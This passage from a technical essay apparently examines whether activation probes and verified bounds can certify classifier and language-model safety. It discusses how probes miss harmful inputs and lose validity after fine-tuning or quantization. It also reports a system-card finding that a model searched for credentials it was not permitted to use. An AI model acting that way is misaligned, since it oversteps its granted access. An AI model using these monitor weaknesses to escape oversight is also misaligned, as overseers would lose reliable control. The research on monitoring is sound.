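The evidence from reading activations is better than this suggests. Kezins and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset, AEGIS 2.0, and tested them on another, ToxiGen, so the AUCs of 0.82 to 0.99 don't come from recognising quirks of the training data. The Llama classifier flagged all 100 harmful test texts. If its threshold had been fixed beforehand, this result would have shown with 95% confidence only that it misses at most about 3% of such texts. But Kezins and colleagues chose the threshold using those same texts, so this limit doesn't apply.

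They report no interventions. None are needed to support the claim that the classifier flags a text, because the classifier computes its decision from the score alone. Interventions would be needed if someone used the same direction to certify that a chatbot won't write toxic replies, since the chatbot may produce its replies without using that score.

The results therefore support the claim that, in every configuration tested, the boxes around the activations of 10,000 texts labelled harmful contain points that the classifier passes as harmless, and the classifier also passes some of the texts themselves. This failure is useful to know about, but the results do not certify any region as safe.

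### Judging the wheels-and-ears check

Mangal and colleagues use "concept" in two ways. They treat concepts as properties of the input when they compare how strongly wheels and ears are present in an image. But they also say that a proved specification would show that the classifier predicts "truck" for the right reasons, which is a claim about what the classifier uses.

The inequality is again a lower bound, so the premise has to rule out false alarms, which here are images that score above 0 for wheels over ears but show ears more strongly.

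All the specifications held only in the single-image boxes, where the proof amounts to calculating a few scores for that image. Which specifications held varied among the other boxes built from groups of similar images. Where a specification failed, the solver measured its largest violation. These violations were smaller in boxes around correctly classified images than in boxes around all the images assigned to the class. Mangal and colleagues expected this because the classifier labels those images correctly. However, the box around the correctly classified images lies inside the larger one, so its largest violation could not have been greater, regardless of how the classifier works.

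The reading evidence has a similar weakness. Mangal and colleagues counted wheels as relevant to trucks if more than 70% of truck images had wheels, then checked whether truck images scored higher for wheels than for irrelevant concepts such as wings. A direction that tracked trucks rather than wheels would also pass this check. A harder test would compare trucks with visible wheels to trucks whose wheels are out of view. RIVAL10 labels the attributes in each image, so it could support this test.

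There is no interventional evidence that the classifier uses wheels, and a proved implication can't replace such evidence. Suppose a classifier outputs "truck" when h1 is above 0, the score for wheels over ears is h2, and h1 and h2 both lie between 1 and 2 throughout a box. The specification "truck implies wheels over ears" holds everywhere in the box, but changing h2 never affects the classification.

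For this network, the missing test needs only arithmetic. ResNet18's last layer is linear, so if A_truck and A_car are its weights for the two classes and u is the direction for wheels over ears, adding t·u to the activation changes the truck logit's lead over the car logit by

t(A_truck − A_car)·u.

If this product were close to 0, increasing the wheels score would hardly affect the choice between truck and car. Even a large value would show only that the classifier uses the direction u, not that u stands for wheels.

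If the solver proved the specification for a box, the evidence supports the claim that whenever the last layer outputs 'truck' for an activation in that box, the affine map sends the activation closer in angle to CLIP's captions about wheels than to its captions about ears. One can add that this ordering usually holds for photographs of trucks. The evidence does not support the claim that the classifier recognises trucks by their wheels.

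### When the model changes

Both the proof and the linking premise concern a network with particular weights, and developers often change a model's weights after deployment. Someone can rerun the verifier on the new weights, but the evidence for the linking premise may still come from the old ones.

Further training can move a concept to a different direction. Suppose it rotates every activation by 90 degrees, turning (h1, h2) into (−h2, h1), and adjusts the later layers so that the outputs stay the same. The two insults from the first toxicity example move from (5, 3) and (3, 5) to (−3, 5) and (−5, 3). Their scores along the old direction, (0.6, 0.8), fall from 5.4 and 5.8 to 2.2 and −0.6, so an upper bound of 2.8 now holds for both. The verifier would prove this bound correctly, and so would give no warning that the bound no longer has anything to do with toxicity.

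*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often real probes become outdated by training linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then testing them unchanged after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added matrices did so in 43% of cases, or 54% when the model was also quantized. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusal least.

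AUC also understates the damage to an upper bound, which depends on the probe's misses. Across all the updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 AUC, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they recovered most of their lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes on models still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. In all nine cases, an affine map between the old and new activations restored the probes' performance without new labels. In the rotation example, such a map replaces the old direction with (−0.8, 0.6), which gives the insults their original scores of 5.4 and 5.8. The verifier must then prove a bound along this new direction.

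After quantization, a probe may work as well as before, but a proof for the original weights doesn't automatically cover the rounded ones.

Restoring a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the direction still has the same effect on behaviour. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the language model's tests, Anthropic compared features before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. The causal effects of individual features often changed, and the researchers had difficulty finding a clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in how active it was. The card doesn't report how many features changed, so we can't use it to estimate how often intervention results stop holding after training. But it does show that a similar activation level before and after training isn't enough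 to conclude that an intervention result still holds.

The same card describes a feature for "unsafe and risky code" on which an upper bound would be risky even without further training. Anthropic steered the model along this feature in a task where it had searched for credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Steering downward reduced the searching because the model did the task by ordinary means, and steering upward reduced it because the model more often refused to continue. In some other tasks, moderate upward steering made the unwanted action more common, and stronger steering then made it less common. An upper bound on such a feature's score could therefore exclude the high scores that lead to refusal while still allowing the lower ones that encourage the action.

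After an update, the experimenter has to choose the direction again, count its misses on newly labelled inputs and, for a claim about behaviour, repeat the interventions. The experimenter needs these results to know which bound the verifier should prove.
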